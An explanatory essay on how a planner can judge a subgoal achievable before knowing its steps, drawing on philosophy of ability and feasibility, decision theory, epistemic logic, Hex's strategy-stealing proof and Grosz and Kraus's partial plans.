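# Planning before the steps are known: how an agent judges that a subgoal can be achieved

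## Plans with unknown steps

Planning is choosing actions ahead of time to reach a goal. Few plans start as a complete list of steps that the planner already knows how to take. Elijah Millgram, reviewing the philosopher Michael Bratman's essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes plans as typically sketchy at first, with details that the planner must fill in when the time comes. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all had to consider what could justify adopting a plan with missing steps.

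In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, John Wentworth gives the example of planning a holiday visit to his parents. He buys plane tickets online, but probably doesn't think about how he will get to the airport until a few days before the flight. He expects that part to be easy, even though he hasn't thought through any particular way of doing it. He could take a train, order a car, or drive and park; he has used all of these before, and any of them would be fine.

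The *goal* is the state the traveller ultimately wants, which is to be at his parents' house two or three days before Christmas. A *subgoal* is a state he means to bring about on the way to the goal, such as being at the airport an hour before take-off. His *abstract plan* is a sequence of subgoals or high-level actions (get a ticket, get to the airport, fly, get to the house), at least some of which he has not worked out as concrete actions. A *gap* is a part of the plan for which he has no concrete actions yet, such as the stretch from his front door to the airport. *Refinement* is the replacement of an abstract step with more concrete ones, as when he decides to walk to the station and take the 7:10 train. The word also refers to the resulting concrete steps.

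A planning program can break each task into smaller tasks until it reaches actions it can carry out directly. Dana Nau's lecture slides illustrate this with an experienced traveller's recipe for any flight: buy the ticket, travel to the local airport, fly, and travel on to the final destination. Alex Lascarides gives a formal version in the lecture *Planning and acting in the real world*. Every high-level action has at least one refinement into a sequence of actions, some of which may be high-level themselves. A refinement made up entirely of primitive actions, which an agent can simply execute, is an implementation. In her example, an agent can get to the airport by driving to the long-term car park and taking the shuttle, which requires a car at home, or by taking a taxi, which requires cash. By her definition, a high-level plan achieves the goal if at least one of its implementations does,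 even if the others fail, because the agent chooses which one to execute.

Gaps in a plan differ in how much the agent already knows about how to fill them. The program in the lecture comes with its refinements listed, and the holiday traveller could list his if asked. In *The Dynamics of Intention*, a paper on how groups plan, George intends to make a Caprese salad and only has to choose whether to get the tomatoes from the grocery store or the farmer's market. Grosz and Kraus (1996) model agents that plan together and address a more serious gap. Agents who take on a joint plan often do not know a complete recipe for what they intend to do, and they may have no list of options to choose from.

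### The problem

The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. A plan succeeds only if the agent can do every part of it.
2. When an agent settles on an abstract plan, it does not know how it will do some of the parts.
3. So its confidence in the plan must rest on something other than having the steps.

In the first premise, the parts of a plan are its subgoals, and the agent may achieve them by any means. If the train does not run and the traveller takes a taxi, the plan has still worked. "Can do every part" also has to mean that the agent can do each part given how it does the others. Buying a cheap ticket for a 6 a.m. departure achieves the subgoal of getting a ticket, but the traveller then can't get there in time on a train that starts running at six.

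The conclusion leaves open whether the confidence is justified. Nearly everyone buys a plane ticket before working out how to get to the airport, and they mostly catch their flights, which counts against a sceptic who says that such confidence is never justified. But the feeling that a part will be easy is not a reliable general rule either. In Wentworth's counterexample, he mistakes the flight for an easy part of his holiday plans and leaves it open until December 22nd, when he finds a service desk at the airport and asks what is available. He may feel just as sure as a traveller who has booked the flight and left only the trip to the airport open. Wentworth calls a constraint that can wait "slack" and one that cannot "taut". Whatever justifies leaving the trip to the airport for later must therefore not apply to the flight as well.

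Booking early has advantages, such as giving the parents a date to plan around, but these matter little if the traveller cannot reach the plane.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) explain why the theory of rational choice does not show how an agent can judge that a subgoal is achievable before knowing the steps. Research on planning in artificial intelligence has mostly looked for methods of searching through possible actions for a sequence that reaches the goal. Decision theory weighs competing options but takes them as given, which assumes that the analysis of means and ends is already complete. A traveller who compares "fly home on the 21st" with "stay put this year" has only partly worked out the first option. To judge what it is worth before he has worked out the missing parts, he needs some idea of how likely they are to succeed.

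### Why planning every detail first is no way out

There are too many possible plans for an agent to make the second premise false by working out every step before it settles on anything. A trip that involves ten decisions with ten options each has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, complete plans. Checking them all at one plan per second would take about 317 years.

Now suppose that the ten decisions fall into five pairs, and that the two decisions in a pair affect each other but not the decisions in any other pair. The planner can then settle each pair separately. Each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, so the planner has 5 × 100 = 500 combinations to check, which takes eight or nine minutes at the same speed.

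Wentworth estimates that his real trip involves hundreds of choices, counting packing, meals and the alarm clock. He thinks the smaller sort of count is usually available because most constraints depend on only a few variables. For example, whether he is at the airport an hour before take-off depends directly on when he arrives and when the plane leaves, but not directly on the ticket price or whether he has packed a toothbrush.

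Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a more dramatic example of the same arithmetic. It describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred possible settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will on average go through half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion, before the door opens. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about fifty tries per dial, or 500 in all. (This matches the 500 above only by coincidence, since Simon's figure is an average and the earlier one is a full count.) Without the clicks, the burglar could still turn each dial separately, but he wouldn't know whether any dial was right until all ten were. The traveller gets something like a click when the airline confirms his booking, but he gets none for the airport leg until he starts working on it.

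Real decisions are rarely as independent as dials. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and across the building in days, so over short periods one can study a room while ignoring the others. He concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but claims that they are common in nature and society. He supports this claim with examples from economics, organisations and chemistry, not with a count.

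A second essay by Wentworth, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022, published as johnswentworth), shows how a weak interaction appears in planning. It describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. His calendar is tight and there are a dozen stores around, so he finds a time slot first and leaves the choice of store for later, when he can pick one near wherever he will be. Then he remembers that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so he needs a slot after which he is going home anyway, probably towards the end of the day. A detail he had put off has changed his first decision, though in this case changing it takes almost no effort.

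A reader of that essay, Leon Lang, objected that finding a free slot or an open store still seems to require checking candidates one by one. Wentworth replied that this is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work goes into reducing a big problem to several small ones. This helps explain how anyone plans at all, but it is less help to someone who wants to fill every gap before settling on anything. To start, he must judge which decisions depend on one another before he has worked them out.

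The right steps may also depend on how things turn out, so a plan with no gaps would need a response to each possible outcome. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) treats the choice of a whole policy, with a response to every contingency, as a single decision. He associates this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". The number of policies grows quickly, even for one leg of a trip. If the traveller has three ways of reaching the airport and might wake up to any of ten combinations of weather and traffic, a policy assigns one way to each combination, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. Taking each combination separately leaves him just thirty options to evaluate, but this covers only the combinations he has listed.

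Savage said that the "look before you leap" principle, carried to its extreme, would have a person choose one policy for his whole life, down to the smallest details. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human power. People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. In practice, they confine their attention to a "small world", a problem simple enough for them to apply the principle. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing small worlds. He believed the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, and observed that people agree about it a good deal in practice.

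Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many of Savage's successors have forgotten the restriction to small worlds and apply his theory everywhere. He holds that an agent can examine every problem in advance only if its world is small enough. A traveller who books a flight without thinking about how to reach the airport has chosen a small world that includes fares and dates but leaves out the trains. Savage's theory helps him choose among flights, but it has no rule for where to draw the boundary of the small world, which he would need to justify leaving out the trains.

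### Three kinds of ignorance

"He does not know how he will get to the airport" can describe several different conditions, and they do not have the same cure.

An agent may not have worked out everything it could from what it already knows. The traveller has the train timetable on his desk and knows when his flight leaves, so he could work out whether the first train of the morning would get him to the airport an hour early, but he hasn't done so. Savage has a purer example in the decimal expansion of π, any digit of which a person could in principle find by thinking hard enough. He remarks that someone who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit on demand. Real people cannot, and for the same reason they don't have time to check all ten billion plans, even if each one is easy to check.

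The agent can learn other things only by observation. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. Even with unlimited time to think, he could not work out whether it is. He can break the egg into the bowl and risk the other five, throw it away and perhaps waste a good one, or break it into a saucer and look, which leaves him a saucer to wash. Looking takes little effort, and he can do it before he risks anything. The traveller, however, can't see whether his train is running until the morning of the flight, weeks after he paid for the ticket.

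An agent may also fail to think of a question that matters to the plan. Suppose the traveller's driving licence, the only identification he carries, expired in November, and it has never occurred to him that it might have. He could find out by glancing at the licence in his wallet, but he has no reason to look. Savage offers a method for a cook who is unsure what his acts will lead to. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, he should list four states of the world instead of two. In each state the egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet. The method works for any question the cook thinks to ask, but he cannot add states for a question that has not occurred to him.

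Experts are in the same position at the edge of their subject. Binmore notes that in science we cannot even guess which sets of possibilities people will later think reasonable, and that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Newcomers meet the difficulty sooner. Wentworth writes that someone entering a field full of "unknown unknowns" may turn out to be completely wrong about which parts are hard and which are easy.

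## What it means for a subgoal to be achievable

When the traveller books his flight, he assumes that he can get to the airport. "Can" could mean four things here. Getting there may be physically possible, which requires only that no law of nature rules it out. It may be within his ability, because he knows how to drive or take a train. He may be likely to succeed if he tries. Or he may be likely to get there, which also depends on whether he tries.

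For the airport trip, all four are usually true together. Only some are true of a novice golfer who would miss a certain long putt 99 times in 100 but sinks it on his first attempt by luck. A different combination is true in a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, which Mandelkern (2024) retells in *Week 3*, a set of notes for a seminar on ability. Sam has such a phobia of red candies that he cannot even try to take one, though he would succeed if he tried.

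| | The novice's long putt | Sam taking a red candy |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Yes | Yes |
| Within the agent's ability | Disputed | No, according to Lehrer |
| Likely to succeed if tried | No | Yes |
| Likely to happen | No | No |

A planner mostly needs to know whether an attempt would probably succeed. A traveller can't decide whether to take the 7:10 train based on how likely he is to be on it, because that depends on his decision.

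### Succeeding if one tries

The conditional analysis of ability holds that "S can do X" means that S succeeds if S tries to do X. David Hume argued for it in 1748, and G. E. Moore revived it in 1912. Mandelkern motivates it with pairs of sentences that seem equivalent, such as "I can swim across this pool" and "If I try to swim across this pool, I'll succeed." People also hesitate over both kinds of sentence in the same cases. For example, they are unsure whether an erratic darts player can hit the bullseye on this throw, and similarly unsure whether he will hit it if he tries.

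The analysis depends on how strong the "if" is. If it requires only that the player might succeed when he tries, he counts as able to hit the bullseye, which is too generous. A stricter version considers the situations where he tries that are most similar to the actual one, and requires him to succeed in all of them. But then "he can't hit the bullseye" means only that he might miss, whereas people normally mean that he will miss. Mandelkern prefers Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, in which only the single closest situation counts. The player either hits the bullseye in that situation or doesn't, and if it is indeterminate which situation is closest, it is also indeterminate whether he can hit it. A planner needs to settle this less, because "he hits it one time in five" is more useful than a yes or a no.

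Even with the right "if", the analysis has well-known counterexamples. It implies that Sam can take a red candy, because he would succeed if he tried. J. L. Austin described a skilled golfer who misses an easy putt by a fluke. The analysis implies that the golfer couldn't make the putt, because he tried and failed, but it still seems that he could have. Trying can also prevent success, as with a man who breathes normally until he tries to. Some abilities don't involve trying at all, such as an elevator's ability to carry 1,500 pounds.

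Another counterexample bears directly on planning. John has arranged to have dinner with Latifa when William invites him to a film. John says he can't go. He would easily get to the cinema if he tried, but he can't both go to the film and keep his plan for dinner.

Mandelkern and two colleagues proposed a repair in 2017. On their *act conditional analysis*, an agent can do X if there is some available action such that the agent would do X if it tried that action. Austin's golfer could have tried aiming a little more to the left. The man who can't breathe normally on purpose could play the piano, and would breathe normally while he played. The available actions normally exclude anything that the agent cannot try to do or that conflicts with its plans, which resolves the cases of Sam and John. However, context determines which actions are available, so the analysis can't be applied until that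 is settled.

Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions. A standard example of a disposition is fragility, the tendency to break when struck (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, an agent with an ability is disposed to succeed when it tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

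An agent may also have an available action that would work but not know which one it is. In Mandelkern's example, Lucie faces 100 buttons. Button 77 will disarm a bomb and the other 99 will detonate it, but she doesn't know which button is the right one. In one sense she can disarm the bomb, because she can press button 77, but in another she almost certainly can't, because if she tries she will probably set it off. The act conditional analysis allows for both senses. If her available actions are the individual button presses, one of them would disarm the bomb. If they are simply "disarm the bomb" and "don't disarm the bomb", trying to disarm it will probably fail. Anyone whose plan relies on Lucie should put her chance of success at one in a hundred.

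### Feasibility in political philosophy

Political philosophers face a similar question when critics dismiss a reform as infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish a yes-or-no sense of feasibility from a graded one. Hamlin (2017) quotes their test for each in *Feasibility Four Ways*. In the yes-or-no sense, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome only if doing so is compatible with every *hard constraint*, such as the laws of logic and nature. In the graded sense, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent is more likely to bring it about, given that the agent tries. *Soft constraints* lower this probability without ruling the outcome out.

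*Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines the two senses in terms of probability. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A that gives O a nonzero probability, written P(O | A) > 0. Its graded feasibility is P(O | max A), the probability of O given the available action most likely to bring it about. For example, to judge how feasible it is to break a window, one considers throwing a brick at it rather than staring at it.

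Her main example is a vineyard whose grapes will go bad unless someone picks them all in time. A fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do would very probably manage it, while a lone picker would not. But anyone reluctant to set the lone picker's chance at exactly zero must call the outcome feasible for her too, in the yes-or-no sense. In the graded sense, it is less feasible for her than for the union. In Lucie's case, the result of the graded formula depends on whose information sets the probabilities. Someone who knows about button 77 would give her best action a probability of success of 1, but on her own information each button has a probability of only 1/100.

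Money and time can also impose hard constraints. Lawford-Smith counts as one the most that a construction project could spend, including whatever the builders could beg, steal or borrow. Such limits may change. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can enrol in a class today and be able to speak it later. Lawford-Smith therefore asks whether an agent has a suitable action within a stated period. This matters for planning because early steps often make later ones possible. For example, the traveller must buy a ticket before he can board the plane.

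Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own motivation because she does not want to let people "off the moral hook". Someone who won't do what he ought to do may still be able to do it. She does count other people's motivation, as part of the circumstances in which he acts. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects to assuming that the agent tries. He treats motivation as a limited resource, like money or technology, and argues that its limits need not reflect badly on anyone. Even virtuous people may be too afraid to try when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate.

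Planners have their own reason to assume that they will attempt a subgoal, since they are deciding whether to attempt it. But the reason is weaker for later attempts. A traveller who books a 6 a.m. flight has to predict whether he will get out of bed at three on the day, much as he predicts whether the taxi driver will turn up, because he can't do it when he books.

If any chance above zero makes an outcome feasible, then whatever has happened was feasible. Lawford-Smith accepts this for the yes-or-no sense, but Southwood and Wiens, in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, reject it. They are answering people who argue that ambitious reforms may well be feasible today because the abolition of slavery once seemed infeasible and happened anyway. Their reply has two premises:

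1. An outcome is feasible only if it would not be a fluke for it to come about.
2. Some things that actually happen are flukes.

Southwood and Wiens argue that something can happen without having been feasible beforehand, because it may have been a fluke. They call an outcome a fluke if it comes about in too small a proportion of the possible situations in which the same circumstances hold. In their example, a group of tipsy, uncoordinated and very short-sighted philosophers play darts. One of them might hit the bullseye, but it would be a fluke. It might not be a fluke if that player had perfect eyesight, had drunk only water all evening and had been training in secret. Southwood and Wiens conclude that the fact that abolition happened does not prove it was feasible, though they do not claim it was infeasible.

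On their view, the novice's long putt was not feasible, but it counts as feasible under Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test, which requires only a chance above zero. Both sides can agree that his chance was 1%, but they differ over how high the chance must be. A threshold of zero is too low for planning, because almost any subgoal an agent would consider has some chance of success. Lawford-Smith herself says that her yes-or-no sense of feasibility is unlikely to be very useful, and she prefers the graded one.

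This also affects what a planner can learn from a single result. A traveller who once reached the gate twenty minutes late and caught his plane only because it was delayed should not plan to be that late again. And Austin's golfer has little reason to give up easy putts after one miss.

### Able to do one or the other

The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that a person can be able to do one of two things without being able to do either of them on request. Someone with an ordinary pack of cards, face down, is able to draw a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other, but is not able to draw a red card on request, or a black one.

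If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or it is possible that it is black. In modal logic, where ◇ means "it is possible that", ◇(A ∨ B) implies ◇A ∨ ◇B. If Kenny is right, the same inference fails for "is able to".

Probabilities make the case less puzzling. An attempt to draw a red or black card succeeds with probability 1, and an attempt to draw a red one with probability 1/2. If "achievable" means having at least a 90% chance of success, drawing a red or black card is achievable but drawing a red one isn't.

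Kenny's case is awkward for the act conditional analysis because, as Mandelkern shows, the analysis makes ability a kind of possibility when combined with Stalnaker's conditional. He leaves open what to say about Kenny's arguments. One possible reply is that the person can draw a red card in the same sense that Lucie can disarm the bomb, since taking some particular card would do it, although being able to in this sense helps him no more than it helps her.

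A planner can make a mistake by checking that a broad subgoal is achievable and then relying on a narrower one. Suppose an airline guarantees a traveller a seat on either the 21st or the 22nd of December, but the airline chooses which day. He can count on being at his parents' house by the night of the 22nd, but not in time for dinner on the 21st, so the rest of his plan has to work for either day.

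The trip to the airport is safer because the traveler chooses between the train and the taxi himself, so only one of them has to work, as in Lascarides's definition. But he must also know which one to choose. A burglar who knows only that some combination opens the safe lacks this kind of knowledge.

### Achievable separately but not together

In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth imagines having $1,000 for a holiday on which the flights cost $800. He uses the example to argue for planning the hardest part first, since he would have to redo any hotel plans that didn't allow for the flights. The example also shows that subgoals can be achievable separately but not together. Suppose the hotel he wants costs $400. He can afford either the flights or the hotel, but not both, because together they cost $1,200. Neither purchase is risky on its own,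 so this problem differs from small risks adding up over a long plan.

Hamlin calls actions *co-feasible* when an agent can do all of them, and warns that assessing actions one at a time will miss conflicts between them. According to Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Wiens goes further and holds that two outcomes are not feasible if the available resources could produce either one but not both. Silva finds this bizarre. He argues that to know whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, he should not have to check that he could also make every other dish and drink he likes. He would assess the cake by itself first, and consider combinations only when deciding what to do overall.

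Silva's reply is convincing for goals that an agent has not adopted, but less so for a planner, who intends to achieve every subgoal in the plan. The traveller has to be able to afford the hotel with the $200 left after the flights, not with the original $1,000. Silva adds that, conversely, some outcomes become feasible only alongside others. If the airline sells the $400 hotel room for $150 to passengers who book a flight, the traveller can afford both.

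### A working definition

For planning, a subgoal is *achievable* if the agent is likely enough to succeed when it tries, given its skills, resources and time. The underlying quantity is a conditional probability:

P(the agent reaches the subgoal by the deadline | it tries, from a given situation, with a given budget and level of skill)

This is close to a definition that Southwood and Wiens attribute to Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood, on which feasibility is a "reasonable probability of success" conditional on trying. The examples above suggest two refinements. The budget and time should be whatever the plan's other subgoals leave over. The attempt should be one the agent could choose using the information it will have when it acts, so Lucie's chance is 1/100 even though pressing button 77 is certain to work.

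The traveller might have a 99% chance of reaching the airport in time with $80 and three hours, but he would have a much lower chance with $5 and forty minutes, even though the distance is the same. The novice's putt has a 1% chance of going in, so it is not achievable by any sensible standard. Sam's candy counts as achievable because the definition leaves out whether the agent will try. If there is only a 10% chance that Sam will bring himself to reach for the candy, a plan that requires him to take one will probably fail, even if he could reach it easily.

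Under this definition, a subgoal can also be achievable without being worth achieving. Lawford-Smith notes that it may be feasible to fly in grape pickers from several countries away, but too expensive to be worth doing. The result doesn't have to last either. Wiens points out that it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, although a nudge will knock it over. Similarly, a traveller who reaches the airport an hour early has achieved that subgoal, even if he then wanders off and misses his plane.

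The probability that counts as "likely enough" depends on the stakes. A 90% chance is plenty for getting a table at a restaurant but may not be for catching the last flight before Christmas. The agent also can't use the definition to estimate the probability before it has worked out the steps.

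## Knowing that there is a way without knowing the way

Someone who has forgotten the combination to their safe knows that some combination will open it, but not which one. Similarly, an agent with a gap in its plan may be certain that some action would fill the gap without knowing which one. Two formulas distinguish knowing that a solution exists from knowing what it is. Let K mean "the agent knows that", let ∃x mean "there is an x such that", and let O(x) mean "dialling x opens the safe".

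- K∃x O(x): the agent knows that some combination opens the safe.
- ∃xK O(x): there is some combination that the agent knows opens the safe.

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, explains the difference using possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that are compatible with what the agent knows. Suppose the owner remembers that the combination starts with 12 and 40, but can't remember whether it ends with 7, 17 or 70. That leaves three possible worlds:

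| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 12-40-7 | Opens | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Dial 12-40-17 | Stays shut | Opens | Stays shut |
| Dial 12-40-70 | Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens |

Each column contains an "Opens", so K∃x O(x) is true. No row has "Opens" all the way across, so ∃xK O(x) is false. The second formula implies the first, but the first does not imply the second. In Moore's example, if there is someone Ralph knows to be a spy, then Ralph knows that there is a spy, but he can know that there is a spy without knowing anyone in particular to be one.

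The owner can know that she should dial the combination and still not know what to do, because "the combination" refers to a different number in each world. Moore makes the same point about telephone numbers. If John knows only that Mary and Bill have the same number, he doesn't know what Bill's number is. He would know if he learned that it was "321-1234", because that refers to the same number in every possible world, while "Mary's telephone number" does not.

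With only three candidates, the owner can dial all of them. The sequence "12-40-7, then 12-40-17, then 12-40-70" opens the safe in every world, so she knows a particular course of action that will work, provided the safe doesn't lock her out after a wrong attempt. Simon's burglar, who faces 100¹⁰ combinations, also has such a sequence, but completing it would take far longer than his lifetime.

### What an agent must know to carry out a plan

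According to Moore, the planning programs of his time usually assumed that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to do something that would achieve it. By that standard, anyone with working fingers can open any combination safe. Moore's own definition adds knowledge. An agent can achieve a goal P by carrying out a plan if either of these conditions holds:

1. The agent knows which action the plan describes, and knows that doing it would bring about P.
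2. There is some action that the agent knows to be the first step of the plan, and it knows that after taking this step it would be able to achieve P by carrying out the rest.

In symbols, let [x]P mean that P would be true after the agent did x:

1. ∃x K(x = plan ∧ [x]P)
2. ∃x K((x, then rest) = plan ∧ [x] Can(rest, P))

In both formulas, ∃x comes before K, so the agent must know of a particular action that it should do next. It doesn't yet have to know of a particular action for each later step, as long as it knows that it will know of one by the time it gets there. Moore thought it would be too strict to require the agent to know the whole sequence at the outset, because it may learn from an early step what to do later.

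Suppose the owner has written the combination on a piece of paper in her desk. She plans to read the paper and then dial the combination. She knows what reading the paper involves, and she knows that once she has read it, she will know which number opens the safe. By Moore's definition she can open the safe, even though she doesn't know the number yet.

Moore analyses what makes a test informative. When a chemist dips litmus paper into a solution, she sees only the colour of the paper. To learn whether the solution is acidic, she has to know that the test took place, what colour the paper turned, and how the colour depends on acidity. Someone who later sees the red paper on the table, without knowing about the test, learns nothing about the solution. A traveller's plan for getting to the airport can include a similar test. On the morning of the flight, he will look up whether the train is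 running and call a taxi if it isn't. As Singh notes, an agent can carry out a conditional plan like this only if it knows whether the condition is true. When he books the flight, the traveller doesn't know whether the train will be running, but he can expect to find out in time.

Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, breaks the required knowledge down further. Agents need recipes for the acts they perform, except for some primitive acts that they can do without one. They must also be able to identify the things involved in an act, such as the safe to open or the terminal to travel to. They may know an act under some descriptions but not others, as when the owner knows one only as "dialling the combination". They also know that the knowledge needed for a complex act comes from the knowledge needed for its parts.

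How much of this a plan must spell out depends on who will carry it out. Ernest Davis, another AI researcher, gave separate accounts of what it means for smart and dumb executors to know how to execute a plan. "Take the train or a taxi, whichever will get you there in time" is enough for a traveller who can read a timetable and work out which to choose. An executor that only follows instructions needs a plan that specifies which one to take.

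Under Moore's definition, a gap is harmless when the agent knows that it will know how to fill it. But he defines "can" in terms of knowledge, and what an agent knows has to be true. A traveller can rarely know that he will know what to do on a morning several weeks away. Usually he can only think it likely, and he needs grounds for thinking so.

### Hex: a proof that supplies no strategy

The board game Hex shows how little it can help to know that a way exists. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, commonly 11 by 11. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of red stones, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. Stones never move or leave the board. Around 1949, the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. His proof, now known as the strategy-stealing argument, goes as follows:

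1. Hex cannot end in a draw. On a full board, the only thing that can stop Red from connecting top to bottom is a blue chain from left to right, and vice versa, so exactly one player has a chain.
2. Hex is finite, involves no luck and hides nothing from either player. In such a game without draws, one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. (One can show this by working backwards from the full boards and marking each earlier position as a win for one side or the other.)
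3. Suppose that the second player has the winning strategy.
4. Then the first player can steal it. She puts her first stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on plays as if she were the second player, mentally flipping the board over its diagonal so that the edges match. If the strategy ever tells her to play where her ignored stone already is, she places a stone on any free cell and ignores that one instead.
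5. The extra stone can't hurt her. In Hex, a stone of one's own can only help to complete a chain or block the opponent's.
6. So the first player would win too. But both players cannot win the same game, so the supposition in step 3 is false, and the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

Someone who follows the proof learns that the first player has a winning strategy, but not what it is. The only strategy the proof describes is the stolen one, and step 6 shows that this strategy does not exist. The proof doesn't identify a good opening either. In step 4, the first player may put her stone "anywhere" only because of a supposition that turns out to be false, and Anatole Beck later proved that opening in one of the board's sharp corners loses.

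The first player does know a procedure that would find a winning strategy, which is to work backwards through every position. But an 11 by 11 board has 121 cells, each empty, red or blue, so there are 3¹²¹ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁵⁷. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need more than 10⁴¹ years to check them all, and even if most never arise in play, too many would remain to search. Researchers have solved smaller boards with cleverer searches, but a novice who moves first against an expert on the full board should not plan on winning just because Nash proved that the first player can.

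Knowing that a way exists is therefore not enough to justify a plan. The agent also needs reason to think it will find the way before it needs it. Existence proofs are still useful because they show that a search can succeed. In most everyday planning, however, existence is easy to establish. A guest at an unfamiliar hotel knows there is some route to the airport, and she can plan on taking it because she can get directions at the front desk in a minute.

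### Grosz and Kraus on partial plans

Grosz and Kraus set out what an agent must believe and intend if it is to hold a plan that it hasn't finished. They use "recipe" for a set of actions that amounts to doing the intended action when an agent performs them under the right constraints. An agent with a partial plan may know only part of the recipe, or none of it. In that case, it must meet four conditions:

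- It believes that a recipe exists.
- It intends to find a complete recipe.
- It has a full plan for finding one.
- It believes that it will be able to perform each step of the recipe it finds, or "contract out" the step to someone else, within constraints such as a deadline.

In one example, Kate buys a bicycle unassembled in a box. She doesn't know how to put it together, but she believes that the instructions in the box are complete and that she can read them. She also believes that she can do whatever they describe or get someone else to do it. She might attach the wheels herself and pay Dan to fit and lubricate the chain. A traveller who takes a taxi contracts out the driving in the same way, so doesn't need to know the roads.

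Both kinds of knowledge from the safe example appear here, but as beliefs, which are weaker than knowledge. Kate only has to believe that there is some recipe she could carry out for assembling the bicycle, but to find that recipe she needs an actual plan, such as opening the box and reading the booklet.

Grosz and Kraus require an agent that *intends* to do something complex to also have a full plan for completing its partial plan. If that second plan could be partial too, the agent might need a third to complete it, and so on forever, without settling on anything it could do.

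These requirements are weaker than they look, because a full plan for finding a recipe can be very simple. If Kate wants to make an appetizer, she can call her mother or look in a cookbook. She can even decide to choose between these options later. Grosz and Kraus say their condition only rules out an agent that is "at a complete loss" about how to find a recipe.

### "Find out how, then do it"

A sceptic can object that conditions this weak let anything pass as a plan. "Find out how to build a web page, then build one" is a sensible plan for a programmer who has never built one, but "find out how to square the circle, then square it" has the same form. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 work on π showed that this is impossible.

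Grosz and Kraus's conditions deal with part of the objection. Anyone who knows of Lindemann's result doesn't believe that a recipe exists, so he can't hold the plan. The Hex novice believes that a winning strategy exists, and she would have no trouble placing the stones. But if she knows how large the search is, she can't believe that she would finish it before the game ends, so she has no full plan for finding the strategy in time.

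However, an agent can meet these conditions and still be mistaken. An amateur who has never heard of Lindemann may believe that a construction exists, intend to look for it in the library, and be confident that he could draw it once he found it. He satisfies all four conditions, but his plan cannot succeed. Grosz and Kraus's definition describes what it is to have a plan, and people can have bad plans, so this is not a flaw in the definition. But for a plan to be reasonable, the agent's beliefs must also have support.

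It helps to split the chance of success into two factors:

P(success) = P(finds a way in time) × P(carries it out | has found it)

Suppose that 98% of bicycle kits come with usable instructions, and that people like Kate follow usable instructions successfully 95% of the time. Her chance of assembling the bicycle is then 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The chance of finding a way to square the circle in time is zero. The Hex novice's chance of finding a way to win in time is close to zero, although she is certain that one exists and could almost certainly carry it out if she found it. The plan "find out how, then do it" sounds equally good in all three cases because it leaves out the chance of finding out how.

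Grosz and Kraus require an agent to believe outright that it can perform the actions it intends. They concede that this is crude and that it would be better to require only that success be likely enough. They kept the stronger requirement because they had not identified a suitable computational model of probable success.

### Uncertainty about what one already knows enough to settle

The amateur is wrong about a mathematical fact, and this makes probability difficult to apply. The axioms of mathematics imply that a circle can't be squared, and the rules of Hex determine which openings win. Moore's theory can't represent ignorance of such facts, because he assumes for simplicity that agents draw every logically valid inference from what they know. He acknowledges that people do not. An agent that did would know a winning strategy for Hex as soon as it learned the rules.

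Similarly, standard probability theory requires that anything logically certain have a probability of 1, and that if A implies B, then B be at least as probable as A. In Savage's example of the ten-thousandth digit of π, a perfectly coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic cannot think there is a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, even though 10% seems right for a person who has not calculated it. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about something that the agent's knowledge already settles.

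*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch et al., 2016) proposes a standard for reasoning well under this kind of uncertainty. In an imagined market, traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more statements. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

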